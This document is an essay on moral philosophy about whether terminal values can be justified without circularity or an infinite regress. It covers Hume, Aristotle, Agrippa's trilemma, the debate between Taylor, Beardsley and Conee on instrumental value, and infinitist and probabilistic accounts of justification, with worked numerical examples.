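# The Grounding Problem for Values: Whether Terminal Values Can Be Justified Without Circularity

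## What it means to justify a terminal value

The grounding problem for values is the question in moral philosophy of whether our most basic values can be justified, and whether this can be done without already taking them for granted. Any judgment that something is worth pursuing relies on some value, and someone can always ask what makes that value worth having. The answer will rely on a further value, on the same one again, or on nothing. The name is not settled, and moral philosophers have mostly discussed the problem under other headings, such as the proof of first principles or the nature of ultimate ends. Metaphysicians use "grounding problem" for an unrelated puzzle about how a statue differs from the clay it consists of.

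The most familiar version of the problem comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can never give a reason for hating pain, because avoiding pain is "an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object". The man may also want health because his work requires it, want to work because he wants money, and want money because it buys pleasure. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure. He adds that people also want virtue for its own sake.

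The man in the example values exercise and money because they help bring about something else, so they have instrumental value for him. Pleasure and the absence of pain are terminal values for him because he values them for their own sake. (Other writers call these final values or ultimate ends. Many also call them intrinsic values, though some reserve that term for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties.) One thing can have both kinds of value. A cellist may play for the sake of playing and also for the sake of her quartet.

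The same questioning works for less self-regarding values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* starts with helping people in need. Helping is good because it is good that people's needs be satisfied, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about their being pleased, one will at some point want to reply that it just is good. This means that the goodness of pleasure does not derive from the goodness of anything else, but a non-evaluative feature can still make pleasure good. Nearly all philosophers accept that a thing has its value because of such features, so someone who thinks pleasure is good in its own right can still say that it is good because it is pleasant.

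### Chains of ends

Two thousand years before Hume, Aristotle gave a reason to think that such chains must stop. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he uses examples from crafts, where bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would never end, and desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that if we desire some end for its own sake, and everything else for the sake of that end, it must be the chief good.

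Many readers have found a mistake here. Even if every chain of ends stops somewhere, the chains need not all stop in the same place. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* credits the translator Terence Irwin with the comparison to roads, which all end somewhere but need not all end in the same town. Reeve, in his notes to the *Ethics*, finds the same apparent slip a page earlier in Aristotle's text, and likens it to inferring from the fact that each boy loves some girl that there is one girl whom all boys love. Hume's man could exercise ultimately to avoid pain and be kind ultimately for the sake of virtue, with no further end that both serve.

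Whether Aristotle made the mistake is another matter. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, lists Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and J. L. Ackrill among those who accuse him, and then offers a reading that clears him. Let Pxy mean that people pursue x because of y. A *universal* end is one because of which people pursue every end, itself included:

∃x∀y Pyx

A *non-instrumental* end is one that people do not pursue because of any other end:

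∃x∀y (y ≠ x → ¬Pxy)

Neither claim implies the other. On the reading Vranas defends, Aristotle takes both as premises rather than deriving the universal end from the non-instrumental one. Suppose that a is a universal end. Then people pursue every other end because of a, so no other end is non-instrumental. By the other premise, some end is non-instrumental, so it must be a. There cannot be a second universal end b, because people would then pursue a because of b, and a would not be non-instrumental. So there is exactly one end of each kind, and it is the same end, which deserves to be called the best good. The argument is valid, but the premise that there is a universal end already contains the contested claim that people pursue everything else because of one end. Aristotle himself leaves room for doubt about this premise a few pages later, when he allows that if there are several ends of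 action, these together will be the good.

Vranas finds a subtler gap in Aristotle's parenthesis about infinity, and Hume's version shares it. Ruling out an endless chain does not show that the chain stops, because it may be a circle. Suppose a man works in order to eat, eats in order to stay healthy, and stays healthy in order to work. He pursues each of these three ends for the sake of another, but there is no infinite series. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe reply that such a man wants none of these things for its own sake, and so gains nothing he really wants even when he gets all three. Vranas answers that he might also want one or more of them for its own sake without breaking the circle. Bernard Williams excluded circles by adding two assumptions that Aristotle does not state: if people pursue x because of y and y because of z, then they pursue x because of z; and people never pursue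 each of two different ends because of the other.

The remaining claim is that desire would be "empty" in an endless chain. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, grants that this appears false as it stands, but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) reads it as a claim about how to live, on which rational agents do better to organise their lives around an end they wish for its own sake. "Empty" then describes a use of practical reason that is possible but deficient. The choice of reading matters for the grounding problem. If the claim is about psychology, it describes how human desire works and leaves open whether people are right to want what they want. If it is about how to live well, Aristotle is already using a value to show that we need a terminal one.

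### Assumption, circle or endless series

Hume and Aristotle trace chains of ends, in which a person wants one thing for the sake of another. A justification is a chain of claims, each meant to support the one before it. A terminal value is by definition the last link in a chain of ends, but the claim that it is valuable need not be the last link in a chain of justification. If someone says that pain is bad in itself, they mean that its badness does not lie in what it leads to, and we can still ask why we should believe them.

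The ancient sceptics had a general method for pressing that demand. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek handbook of scepticism from around 200 CE, reports five "modes", or patterns of argument, for bringing people to suspend judgement. Three of them concern proof:

1. **Endless series.** Whatever someone offers as proof needs a further proof, and that one another, so that the argument never gets a starting point.
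2. **Assumption.** The speaker, driven back, takes something for granted without proving it.
3. **Circle.** The proof depends for its own support on the very thing it was supposed to prove.

The modes are traditionally credited to a sceptic named Agrippa, and the three-way choice is often called Agrippa's trilemma. The German philosopher Hans Albert renamed it the Münchhausen trilemma in 1968, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

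Sextus Empiricus gives three objections to relying on assumption, though it may seem the natural choice for values. First, anyone may assume the opposite with equal right. If a hedonist assumes that pleasure alone is good in itself, an opponent may assume that it is not. Second, if the assumption is true, assuming it when it ought to be proved makes it suspect, and if it is false, the argument has a faulty foundation. Third, if assumption is acceptable at all, one could assume the conclusion directly, so someone who may assume that pleasure is good could just as well assume that exercise is good.

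These complaints count against *bare* assumption. They have less force if a starting point can have some credential other than an argument, such as self-evidence, since the opposite assumption will usually lack it. The trilemma therefore needs the premise, made explicit in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs. If that principle applies to every belief, the three bad outcomes follow. Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, explains that all three modes are needed because each blocks a response that the others allow. Foundationalists, who think that some beliefs are justified without support from others, face the charge of assumption. Coherentists, who think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, face the charge of circularity, and infinitists accept the endless series. Any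 account of how values are justified must either face one of these three charges or reject the principle that generates them.

The sceptic does not refute himself by relying on a principle about justification that he has not proved. Machuca points out that the Pyrrhonian sceptic need not endorse the principle. He borrows it from his opponents, who themselves reject circular proofs and bare assertion when other people offer them, and he holds them to it.

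Machuca's discussion of disagreement bears on values too. Some epistemologists think one may not demand grounds for a belief without a concrete reason to doubt it. Jonathan Barnes holds that the trilemma can arise without an actual dispute, because one can ask for the grounds of any belief. For values the difference may not matter much, because people do disagree about them. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself. The American philosopher William Frankena's list of such goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, also includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. At least one of these parties is wrong about terminal values, if anyone can be wrong about them.

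### Two kinds of circularity

"Circular" covers two faults that need separate treatment. One is *premise circularity*, in which an argument's conclusion is already among its premises. Hume gives the example of an imaginary opponent who says that morality consists in the relation of actions to the rule of right. When asked how we discover this rule, the opponent says that reason finds it by examining the moral relations of actions. The rule and the moral relations are therefore each determined by the other. An argument of this kind cannot give anyone who doubts the conclusion a reason to accept it, since they will doubt the premise as well.

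*Epistemic circularity* arises when someone relies on a faculty, method or set of values to show that it is trustworthy. Suppose a woman checks whether her memory is reliable by recalling how often it has been right. "My memory is reliable" is not one of her premises, but she is justified in believing those premises only if it is true. Unlike the argument made by Hume's opponent, her check could have gone against her, because she might have recalled many errors. Someone who uses their values to evaluate those same values is in the same position.

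Hanna (2022), in *The Axiocentric Predicament, And What To Do About It*, builds on Harry Sheffer's 1926 remark about logic: "In order to give an account of logic, we must presuppose and employ logic." Hanna argues that the same is true of normativity, by which he means people's having aims, ideals and values and treating these as guides and reasons. Evaluating, explaining and justifying are themselves activities with norms, he reasons, so we have to use some normativity to evaluate, explain or justify any of it. He calls this the axiocentric predicament, from the Greek word for "worthy".

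I think few would deny that the observation is right. It implies that nobody can justify the whole of normativity from a standpoint outside it, but not that each terminal value has to be its own justification. A person who doubts whether honour is good in itself may test the idea with norms of consistency and evidence that have nothing to do with honour.

Hanna also wants a stronger version, in which every justification presupposes a highest good, and for this he borrows Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. He lists every ordinary value as a rational number and uses the list's diagonal to construct a value that the list does not contain. This does not establish a highest good, because a number missing from a list of rational numbers may be quite small, and nothing guarantees that anything in the world has that much value. Hanna accepts the circle as benign. He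 postulates a "proto-morality" innate in every rational human being, which we use in constructing any moral theory, and takes the circle to reveal how value is built into us. If he is right, that would explain why we cannot reason independently of our values, but it would not show that those values are correct. A creature with a different innate proto-morality could make the same argument about its own values.

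### Justification, cause and motive

Hanna's remedy has a common flaw, which is that he answers a request for a justification with an account of where something comes from. Justifying a value means showing why it is right to hold it, whereas tracing its causal history means showing how a person or a people came to hold it, whether through upbringing, religion, natural selection, or an argument with a friend. Aristotle requires that students of ethics have had a good upbringing, because someone brought up well "has or can easily get starting-points". He may be right about how people acquire their starting points. But a bad upbringing supplies them too, and we need to know something about what is good to tell which upbringing was the good one.

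In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche recalls asking under what conditions human beings invented the judgements "good" and "evil" and, as a separate question, what value those judgements themselves have. He writes that his theories about the origin of morality were only one means among many to investigating its value, which was what concerned him. He demands that people question the value of moral values, which everyone had taken as beyond question, and he thinks this requires knowing their history. If pity and self-denial turned out to be symptoms of exhaustion, that would count against them, but only for someone who already thinks exhaustion bad and vitality good. Nietzsche's own tests also assume that some things are valuable. He asks whether morality has helped or hindered human well-being, and whether it has kept the species from its greatest power and splendour,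 but one may question the value of power and splendour too. History can matter a great deal to a justification, for example as evidence that a belief came from an unreliable source, but it counts for or against a value only when combined with an evaluative premise.

A motive, by contrast, is whatever moves a person to act or to adopt an attitude, and it can be present without any justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which an evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you an excellent motive to value him, but it doesn't show that he is good. It may also give you a good reason to value him, though philosophers disagree about how to classify that reason.

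Hume does not clearly separate cause, motive and justification. He first denies that one thing can always be *desired* for the sake of another, then concludes in the next sentence that something must be *desirable* in its own right, through its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". In the same appendix he says that reason is "cool and disengaged" and does not motivate action, but only shows us the means to happiness. The first impulse to act comes from what he calls taste, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain at things. As psychology, this explains well why the questioning of the man who exercises stops when he reaches a motive that rests on no further motive. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) rejects some readers' conclusion that Hume thought morality baseless, arguing that he was not a moral sceptic and gave reason a major role in determining moral principles. But even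 if a man can give no further reason for hating pain, it remains an open question whether he is entitled to hate it without one.

### Three questions

Someone who demands a justification for a terminal value may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Aristotle thought that derived value cannot exist without underived value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same position. Both hold that if one thing gets its goodness from another, and that from a third, we must eventually reach something good in its own right. Even if this structural claim is correct, it establishes only the conditional that if exercise is good because of what it leads to, then something is good underivatively. It does not identify what that something is. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value, can accept the conditional and still deny that exercise is good.

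*What could justify the belief that some particular thing is a terminal value?* The trilemma applies directly to this question because it concerns a claim and its support. Knowing that the chains stop somewhere does not help us choose between the hedonist's single terminal value and Frankena's long list. We also cannot settle the choice by looking at results, as we can when asking whether exercise is good, because the dispute is over which results count. For this reason, John Stuart Mill conceded that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense.

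A person may justifiably believe that something is good in itself and still wonder why she should be guided by it. The gap is easiest to see through the encyclopedia's distinction between what is good and what is good *for* someone. A villain's health is good for him, apart from anything it leads to. His neighbour can agree and still ask why she should spend an afternoon driving him to the doctor.

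Hume would answer the question about guidance by saying that people's sentiments already guide them. That may satisfy most people most of the time, but it does not answer someone who lacks those sentiments. Hume's own example is the emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. Hume says that Nero knew every relevant fact, and that revenge, fear or interest prevailed in him over duty and humanity. We detest him because "from the rectitude of our disposition" we have feelings against which he had hardened himself. But we judge our disposition to be upright by our own sentiments, which Nero, by hypothesis, did not share.

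## Whether a chain of values can go on without end

Aristotle thought that a series of ends has to stop, and most philosophers have thought the same about value. If exercise is good only because it brings health, and health is good only because of something else, the goodness seems to need a source. In the 1960s three American philosophers, Paul Taylor, Monroe Beardsley and Gilbert Harman, disagreed, holding that things could be valuable as means even if nothing was good in itself. If they were right, someone could ask "what is that good for?" forever and get a true answer every time, and there might be no terminal value to justify.

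### Borrowed value

In the doctoral dissertation *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, Conee (1980) examines all three denials and finds that much depends on what one means by instrumental value. Beardsley had put the argument he opposed in terms of borrowing. On this argument, an instrumentally valuable thing "borrows its value" from another thing. If that thing has also borrowed its value, the value must have come from a third thing, and so on. Something must own the value, or there would be none to lend. Conee compares this to the argument that God must exist as the first cause of everything else.

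If "instrumentally valuable" means "leading to something intrinsically good", then instrumental value requires intrinsic value by definition. But Conee thinks this definition misses what people mean. Suppose the pleasantness of a holiday is good in itself, but the holiday later causes exactly enough trouble to cancel that good. A train ticket that leads only to this holiday fits the definition, though nobody would call it useful. Beardsley preferred to define a means as valuable if it leads to something that has value of any kind. Conee narrows this to something good *overall*, meaning that its good sides outweigh its bad ones. This definition leaves open whether usefulness requires an intrinsic good.

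Beardsley's first objection was that one can assert instrumental value and deny intrinsic value without contradiction, so the borrowing argument cannot be a purely formal proof. This objection is weak, as Conee notes, because some obvious truths do not follow from definitions alone, and "red is a colour" seems to be one.

Beardsley's more interesting example is health. He thought we plainly know that health is useful, and that we learn this by observation. Good health does not get in the way of our pursuits, while poor health brings difficult problems and leaves us less able to solve them. A doctor can establish all this without any opinion about what is good in itself. If usefulness depended on intrinsic goodness, one might expect that we would have to know what was good in itself before we could know that anything was useful.

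Conee replies that Beardsley's observations show only that health helps people get what they are after. To know that health leads to something good, the doctor would also need to know that it is good for people to be free to follow their pursuits. Conee gives the example of a world with nothing good in it, where consulting an authority on painless suicide might usually get people what they seek. The consultation would then be useful in the same way that these observations show health to be useful. The only reason this kind of usefulness does not depend on intrinsic goodness is that it does not depend on the value of the end at all, so a poisoner's skill has it too.

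Beardsley also had a more general reason for distrusting intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Dewey's pragmatism. Dewey thought that the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and that an end in one context is a means in another, so a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Beardsley concluded that all value is extrinsic, meaning that everything valuable is valuable because of its relation to something else. He added that we could never know that a thing had intrinsic value, so such value could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia answers that something may have a property even if nobody can know that it does. That is correct, but a value nobody could know about would not help anyone justify a terminal value.

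Taylor's denial, from 1961, is the most direct. He saw nothing inconsistent in a world where the value of each thing depends on the value of another, without end. He imagined its inhabitants as practical people who know how to get things done but have "no reason for getting one thing done rather than another". Conee objects that Taylor has described people who *judge* things to be good as means, and that they may be wrong. Taylor's own description makes the difficulty worse, because if each thing in his world really were good, its goodness would presumably give people a reason to bring it about. He denies that they have such reasons, which makes his world sound like one without value.

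Harman, writing in 1967, also thought that there could be an infinite series in which each thing is desirable only because the next one is. He needed the notion of *basic* intrinsic value to try to explain why people find this impossible. The encyclopedia illustrates the need for this notion with an example. Suppose a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so it should be worth 60. The three possible pairs of these goods are also parts of the whole, and they are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding the pairs raises the total to 180, which counts every good three times. Assigning basic intrinsic value only to the three original goods, and computing everything else from them, avoids this.

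Let B(y) be the basic intrinsic value of an outcome y, and P(y | x) the probability of y given x. The total value of x is then

V(x) = Σ B(y) · P(y | x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. Suppose a medicine has a 60 per cent chance of giving a patient the joy of recovery, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of giving her a painful rash, worth −5. If nothing else is at stake, the value of administering it is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If every outcome has a basic intrinsic value of zero, every term in the sum is zero, and so is the value of everything.

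This proves that value must start somewhere only if one accepts the formula, which already assumes that total value consists entirely of basic intrinsic value weighted by probability. Taylor denies this. Harman himself doubted that a suitable function B exists, and ended his paper unable to show that other intrinsic value is a sum of basic intrinsic value. He also argued that several theories of intrinsic value can account for the same judgements about what is desirable, which would make the choice between them arbitrary. If so, we could not infer people's terminal values from their judgements about means, however many we collected.

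Conee also points out that the formula gives the medicine a positive value even if the patient never recovers, because a likely joy is enough. So even if B exists, a thing can have value in a world where nothing intrinsically good ever happens. Conee doubts, though, that a thing is desirable if it is merely likely to do good and would in fact do only harm. The formula still requires terminal values, because we cannot use it without deciding which outcomes *would* be good in themselves if they happened.

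### Preventing harm and producing good

Conee thinks the borrowing argument fails for a simpler reason. The Dutch boy who put his finger in the dike did something valuable even if nothing intrinsically good came of it, because he prevented a catastrophe. Similarly, a treatment that stops a pain is worth having even if the patient feels nothing pleasant afterwards. Neither the boy's act nor the treatment borrows its value from an intrinsic good. The encyclopedia gives a slightly more extreme example, in which an aspirin prevents a pain from starting in a world where nothing else intrinsically good or bad ever occurs, and taking it still seems to have been a good idea.

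These examples refute the claim that useful things require the existence of something good in itself. As Conee recognises, they do not help Taylor, because they involve no endless chain. The aspirin is useful because pain would have been bad, and the claim that pain is bad in itself needs justifying as much as the claim that pleasure is good in itself. The encyclopedia suggests a version of the dependence claim that survives the examples, namely that we understand extrinsic value in terms of intrinsic value. On this version, useful things can exist even if nothing intrinsically good or bad does, but we could not explain what makes them useful without mentioning what would be good or bad in itself.

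Conee does not stop at the refutation. Many people feel that merely removing an evil is not good enough, and that a truly useful thing must help to bring about something "positively worthwhile". By this he means something that is still good overall after we have discounted whatever value it and its effects have through preventing evils. Usefulness of this more demanding kind does require an intrinsic good, he thinks, and he offers a proof:

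1. Take any world in which nothing intrinsically good occurs. Put together all the positively worthwhile events that have causes in this world, and treat them as one compound event.
2. An event is useful in the demanding sense only if it helps to cause something in this collection. So no event is more useful than the collection is worthwhile.
3. A member could make the collection worthwhile by being intrinsically good or by causing something worthwhile. By hypothesis, no member is intrinsically good.
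4. Anything worthwhile that a member causes is itself in the collection. If we count the effect's worth, we must not also count the worth that the cause gets from producing it, since this would count the same worth twice.
5. That leaves only intrinsic value to count, and there is none on the positive side. So the collection is not worthwhile, and nothing in this world is useful in the demanding sense.

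The fourth step works well for a finite chain. Suppose a letter leads to a meeting, and the meeting leads to a friendship that is good in itself. We count only the friendship's value, because it already includes the value of the letter and the meeting.

In an endless chain of the kind Taylor imagined, with its events numbered, we ignore the worth of event 2 because event 3 represents it, the worth of event 3 because event 4 represents it, and so on, so we never count anything. Conee's reason for ignoring a cause's worth was that we had counted it when we counted the effect, but here we ignore the effect's worth as well. A finite stretch does not have this problem. By Conee's rule, events 2 to 100 are together worth as much as event 100, which Taylor supposes to be worth something because of event 101. The total comes out at zero only when we apply the rule to the whole endless chain. So Conee's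 argument seems to depend on the claim, which Taylor rejects, that nothing has worth unless that worth ultimately comes from an intrinsic good.

A stronger objection to Taylor starts from the encyclopedia's claim that extrinsic value adds nothing to the value in the world. If we found a quicker way to bring about the friendship and skipped the letter, the world would be no worse, as long as nothing else of intrinsic value was affected. If means never add value, then Taylor's world, which contains only means, is no better than an empty one, and it is hard to see how anything in it could be an improvement. Taylor could reply that means do add value, but then we could make the world better by taking a longer route to the same friendship, with more letters and meetings. I doubt that many people would accept this, which counts heavily against Taylor's view but does not show that it is inconsistent.

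Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, argues more cautiously that the regress proves we cannot think about moral value without the *idea* of intrinsic value, but not that anything has intrinsic value. This fits the examples of the dike and the aspirin, where the goodness of an act depends on what would have been bad. A nihilist could also accept this conclusion and say that our moral thinking relies on an idea that applies to nothing. Someone who thinks of morality in Tanner's way needs some terminal value, but her argument does not show which one.

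### A ring and a chain in numbers

Defenders of the borrowing argument want to exclude circles as well as endless chains, and the course notes *Jamieson on Intrinsic Value* list both. The following figures, invented for this report, help show what goes wrong when all value depends on other value.

Take again the man who works to eat, eats to stay healthy and stays healthy to work. Suppose that none of these is worth anything on its own, and that each is worth half as much as the thing it serves. Perhaps it leads to that thing only half the time. Then

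v(work) = ½ v(eating), v(eating) = ½ v(health), v(health) = ½ v(work).

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives v(work) = ⅛ v(work). Only zero satisfies this, so all three are worthless.

If each is worth exactly as much as the next, all three have the same value, but we can't tell from the relations between them what that value is. It could be 5 or 5,000. It could also be −3, in which case the man's life is a circle of evils, each bad because it leads to the next.

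In an endless chain the factor of one half no longer forces everything to be zero. If v₀ = ½v₁, v₁ = ½v₂ and so on, then each value is double the one before it:

vₙ = 2ⁿ · v₀.

If the first thing is worth 1, the tenth thing after it is worth 1,024 and the twentieth is worth more than a million. But the first thing could also be worth 3, or −1, since the equations hold for any starting value. People sometimes trade like this in a financial bubble, where each buyer pays for something nobody wants to keep, expecting the next buyer to pay more. If there is any limit to how good or bad a thing can be, doubling eventually exceeds it, and zero is again the only solution.

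So Taylor was right that his world involves no contradiction, at least in the arithmetic. But if all value in a chain depends on later value, the chain does not determine how much anything in it is worth, or even whether it is good or bad.

The result changes if each thing also has some value of its own. Let this be 1, so that each thing is worth 1 plus half the value of the next. In the ring, all three are now worth exactly 2. In the endless chain, a value of 2 at every point also works, and it is the only solution if there is a limit to how good or bad things can be. (Without such a limit, 3, 4, 6, 10 and so on would work as well.)

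This chain has no last member, yet everything in it has a definite positive value. Someone might live like this, always enjoying what she is doing and always doing it partly for the sake of something further. Aristotle's argument does not distinguish the requirement that a chain of ends must stop from the requirement that some of its members must have value apart from what they lead to. Only the second must be met for the things in the chain to be good.

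### Endless reasons

Even if value needs a source, reasons might not need one. Infinitists hold that a justified belief that pain is bad in itself rests on reasons, which rest on further reasons, and so on without end. The American philosopher Peter Klein defended this view in a series of articles that began in 1998, but it remains unpopular.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* gives two conditions for a reason to improve a belief's justification. The reason must not be the belief itself or a conjunction that includes it, since that would be circular. No reason is sufficiently justified without a further reason, since stopping at any one would be arbitrary. If both conditions hold, the chain of reasons has no end.

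Someone might object that if each reason in the chain gets its justification from the next, none is ever justified. The same objection applies to Taylor's borrowed value. Infinitists answer that the objection assumes reasoning only passes justification along, whereas they think reasoning produces it. On their view, giving a good reason for a belief makes the belief better justified, even before one gives a reason for that reason, and giving the further reason improves it again. A juror who can say why she trusts a witness seems better justified in that trust than one who cannot, even though neither has traced her reasons back very far.

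Jeremy Fantl argued for infinitism in 2003 from the fact that justification comes in degrees. Infinitists can explain this easily, because a person who extends a series of good reasons is better justified than before. Fantl argues that foundationalists find it harder to say what *complete* justification would be. Suppose they say that a starting point is completely justified if it comes from a perfectly reliable source. If you then acquire a reason to believe that the source is reliable, you are better justified than before, so your justification was not complete. John Turri replied on the foundationalists' behalf that complete justification could consist in having infinitely many reasons, each adequate by itself.

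The oldest objection to infinitism is that people's minds are finite. *Infinitism And Epistemic Normativity* (Podlaskowski and Smith, 2011) explains Klein's reply that a person does not have to go through the whole series, because further reasons only need to be available to her. Money in a bank account is available in this sense to someone who can legally withdraw it, even if she does not know it is there. Klein distinguishes two kinds of justification. A *proposition* is justified for someone if an endless series of non-repeating reasons for it is available to her. Her *belief* in it is justified if she has traced these reasons as far as the context requires. So the series must be endless, but she can stop partway through it, and her justification is always provisional.

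Podlaskowski and Smith do not think this is enough. Each reason supports only the one before it, so a person can use a distant reason only if she can reach its place in the series. Her dispositions end when she dies, and long before then she is likely to start guessing or become bored. Many of the supposedly available reasons are therefore not available to her. They add that we cannot be obliged to have justified beliefs if nobody could ever have one, and conclude that we should reject infinitism.

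With terminal values, the trouble usually starts much earlier. Hume's man says he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Klein could allow him to stop there, since his friends are unlikely to press him. But if infinitism is true and the man is justified in thinking pain bad in itself, a further reason must be available to him, and another after that. Hume thought there was none, and an infinitist needs to describe at least a few.

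Aikin (2014), in *Prospects for Moral Epistemic Infinitism*, considers what they could look like. He discusses three models:

- **Piggyback infinitism.** Moral justification is endless only because the empirical justification it relies on is endless. A nurse may believe that she should not give a patient penicillin because he is allergic to it. Her reasons for thinking him allergic may go on forever, but they are not reasons for thinking that it is bad to harm him.
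- **Empiricist infinitism.** An infinite chain of descriptive facts justifies a normative rule. In an egoist version, the facts would presumably concern the agent's own interests, and in a sentimentalist version, people's feelings.
- **Rationalist infinitism.** An infinite chain of *normative* reasons justifies a moral rule. Aikin presents this as a mixed view, which combines moral intuitions with the demand for reasons.

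The piggyback model doesn't solve the grounding problem, because it supplies endless reasons for everything except the terminal value. In the empiricist model, the reasons do bear on the terminal value, but a further claim has to connect them to it. Suppose a sentimentalist has infinitely many facts about how people react to cruelty. Another such fact wouldn't answer someone who asks why these reactions should guide him. The sentimentalist has to claim that people ought to be guided by their feelings, or that wrongness just consists in such reactions, and that claim needs support too.

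So only the rationalist model could justify values by other values without end. It avoids the gap between facts and norms because every link is normative. It is also the most demanding model, because we would need an endless supply of different normative reasons for each of our values. The role that Aikin gives to intuitions may help here, but it also makes the view look less like pure infinitism. He makes a similar compromise in his book on the regress problem, where, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review *Epistemology and the regress problem*, he treats foundational empirical support as necessary but not sufficient for justification. In *Epistemic infinitism*, Aikin (2018) notes that some versions of infinitism are consistent with foundationalism and others with coherentism.

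Another difficulty is that endless series of reasons are easy to invent. Let H be the claim that honour is good in itself. One can support H with S₁, the sentence "R₁, and if R₁ then probably H", where R₁ is any statement unrelated to honour. One can then support S₁ with "R₂, and if R₂ then probably S₁", where R₂ is another unrelated statement, and so on without end. Because of the word "probably", no step implies H, so the series does not break the rule against circles. But someone who thinks honour worthless can build a series of the same form for the opposite claim. Infinitists do not have to accept both, because they regard their two conditions as necessary, not sufficient. They need a further condition to distinguish good reasons from sentences that merely form a series. The two opponents will probably disagree about which reasons are good, because they disagree about what matters.

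Demircioğlu (2020), in *Epistemic Infinitism, the Reason-Giving Game, and the Regress Skeptic*, argues that the feature of infinitism that seems to let its defenders silence the sceptic also exposes them to a new sceptical attack. Aikin lists the question of whether infinitism is really a form of scepticism among the view's main challenges. The suspicion is understandable, because an infinitist can always promise another reason, but wherever she stops, only that promise supports the last reason she gave.

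### Probabilities without a starting point

Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have argued that some infinite regresses of reasons can be completed. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) illustrates the ordinary regress with someone who fears that there is a venomous snake under the bed. A neighbour says that one has escaped. The neighbour heard this from the police, the head of police heard it from the director of the zoo, and the director heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each report is a reason to believe the one before it.

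None of these reasons is conclusive. If the police are right then the neighbour is probably right, and if they are wrong he might still be right by luck. Let A₀ be the claim we want to justify, A₁ the reason for it, A₂ the reason for A₁, and so on without end. Let a be the probability of a claim if the reason for it is true, and b its probability if the reason is false. Since A₁ must be either true or false,

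P(A₀) = a · P(A₁) + b · (1 − P(A₁)) = b + (a − b) · P(A₁).

To use this we need P(A₁), for which we need P(A₂), and the regress seems to have begun again. But suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.9 and b is 0.2 at every link. If we knew nothing at all about P(A₁), then P(A₀) could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. If we replace P(A₁) by 0.2 + 0.7 · P(A₂), the range is narrower, because what we do not know now gets multiplied by 0.7 twice. It keeps shrinking as we go further back:

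| Links followed | Lowest possible P(A₀) | Highest possible P(A₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

After ten links, switching the far end from certainly false to certainly true changes the result by at most 0.028 (0.7 to the power of ten). If the chain is endless, the result is exactly b / (1 − a + b), or about 0.667.

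This is an answer to the sceptic's complaint that an endless series never gives an argument its starting point, because the claim gets a definite probability without a first reason. It also somewhat weakens the objection from finite minds, since we can know that the distant links hardly matter without reaching them. But we do need to know a and b for every link, or at least that they stay within certain limits.

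The values of a and b may be hidden foundations, since the whole of the 0.667 comes from them. If we keep a at 0.9 and raise b to 0.6, the result rises to 0.857, and if we lower b to 0.02, it falls to 0.167. If b is zero, so that no claim can be true without its reason, the result is zero. If a is also 1, so that each claim is true exactly when the next one is, any probability will do as long as all the claims share it. The ring of work, food and health had these same outcomes. An endless chain does not produce a probability by itself, just as it did not produce value. The result depends on b, the chance that each claim is true even if its reason is false.

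One can defend Peijnenburg and Atkinson by saying that a and b are not foundations in the usual sense, which are claims we accept without further reasons and use to derive others. We can accept that the neighbour is right nine times out of ten when the police are right without accepting that either of them is right now. Everyone also needs assumptions of this kind. Even a foundationalist who starts from the curator's report has to know how likely it is to reach the bedroom undistorted.

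But this defence does not meet the sceptic's original demand for a reason behind *every* belief. The sceptic will ask why we believe that a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, and if we answer with another endless chain, it will have its own a and b. *Infinite epistemic regress and internalism* (2014) raises a related objection, that Peijnenburg and Atkinson fail to address the traditional regress problem because they do not adopt all three of the assumptions that underlie it. The article also criticises their notion of making a claim probable.

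We can apply the model to values by letting A₀ be a claim such as "pleasure is good in itself" and asking how probable it is. For snakes and neighbours, we can estimate a and b from experience by checking how often such reports turn out to be right. We have no comparable record of how often claims about intrinsic value have been true when the reasons for them were true, and we could not compile one without already knowing which things have intrinsic value. A hedonist and her opponent may choose very different numbers, and although the formula will give each of them a precise result, they cannot use it to decide whose numbers are right.

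The model might instead describe worth rather than probability. Then b is the value each thing has on its own, and the multiplier a − b is the share of the next thing's value that it receives. The endless chain in which everything was worth 2 has this form. It gave each thing a value of 1 apart from what it led to, and anyone who proposes such a chain for pleasure, knowledge or friendship will have to explain why these things have that value.

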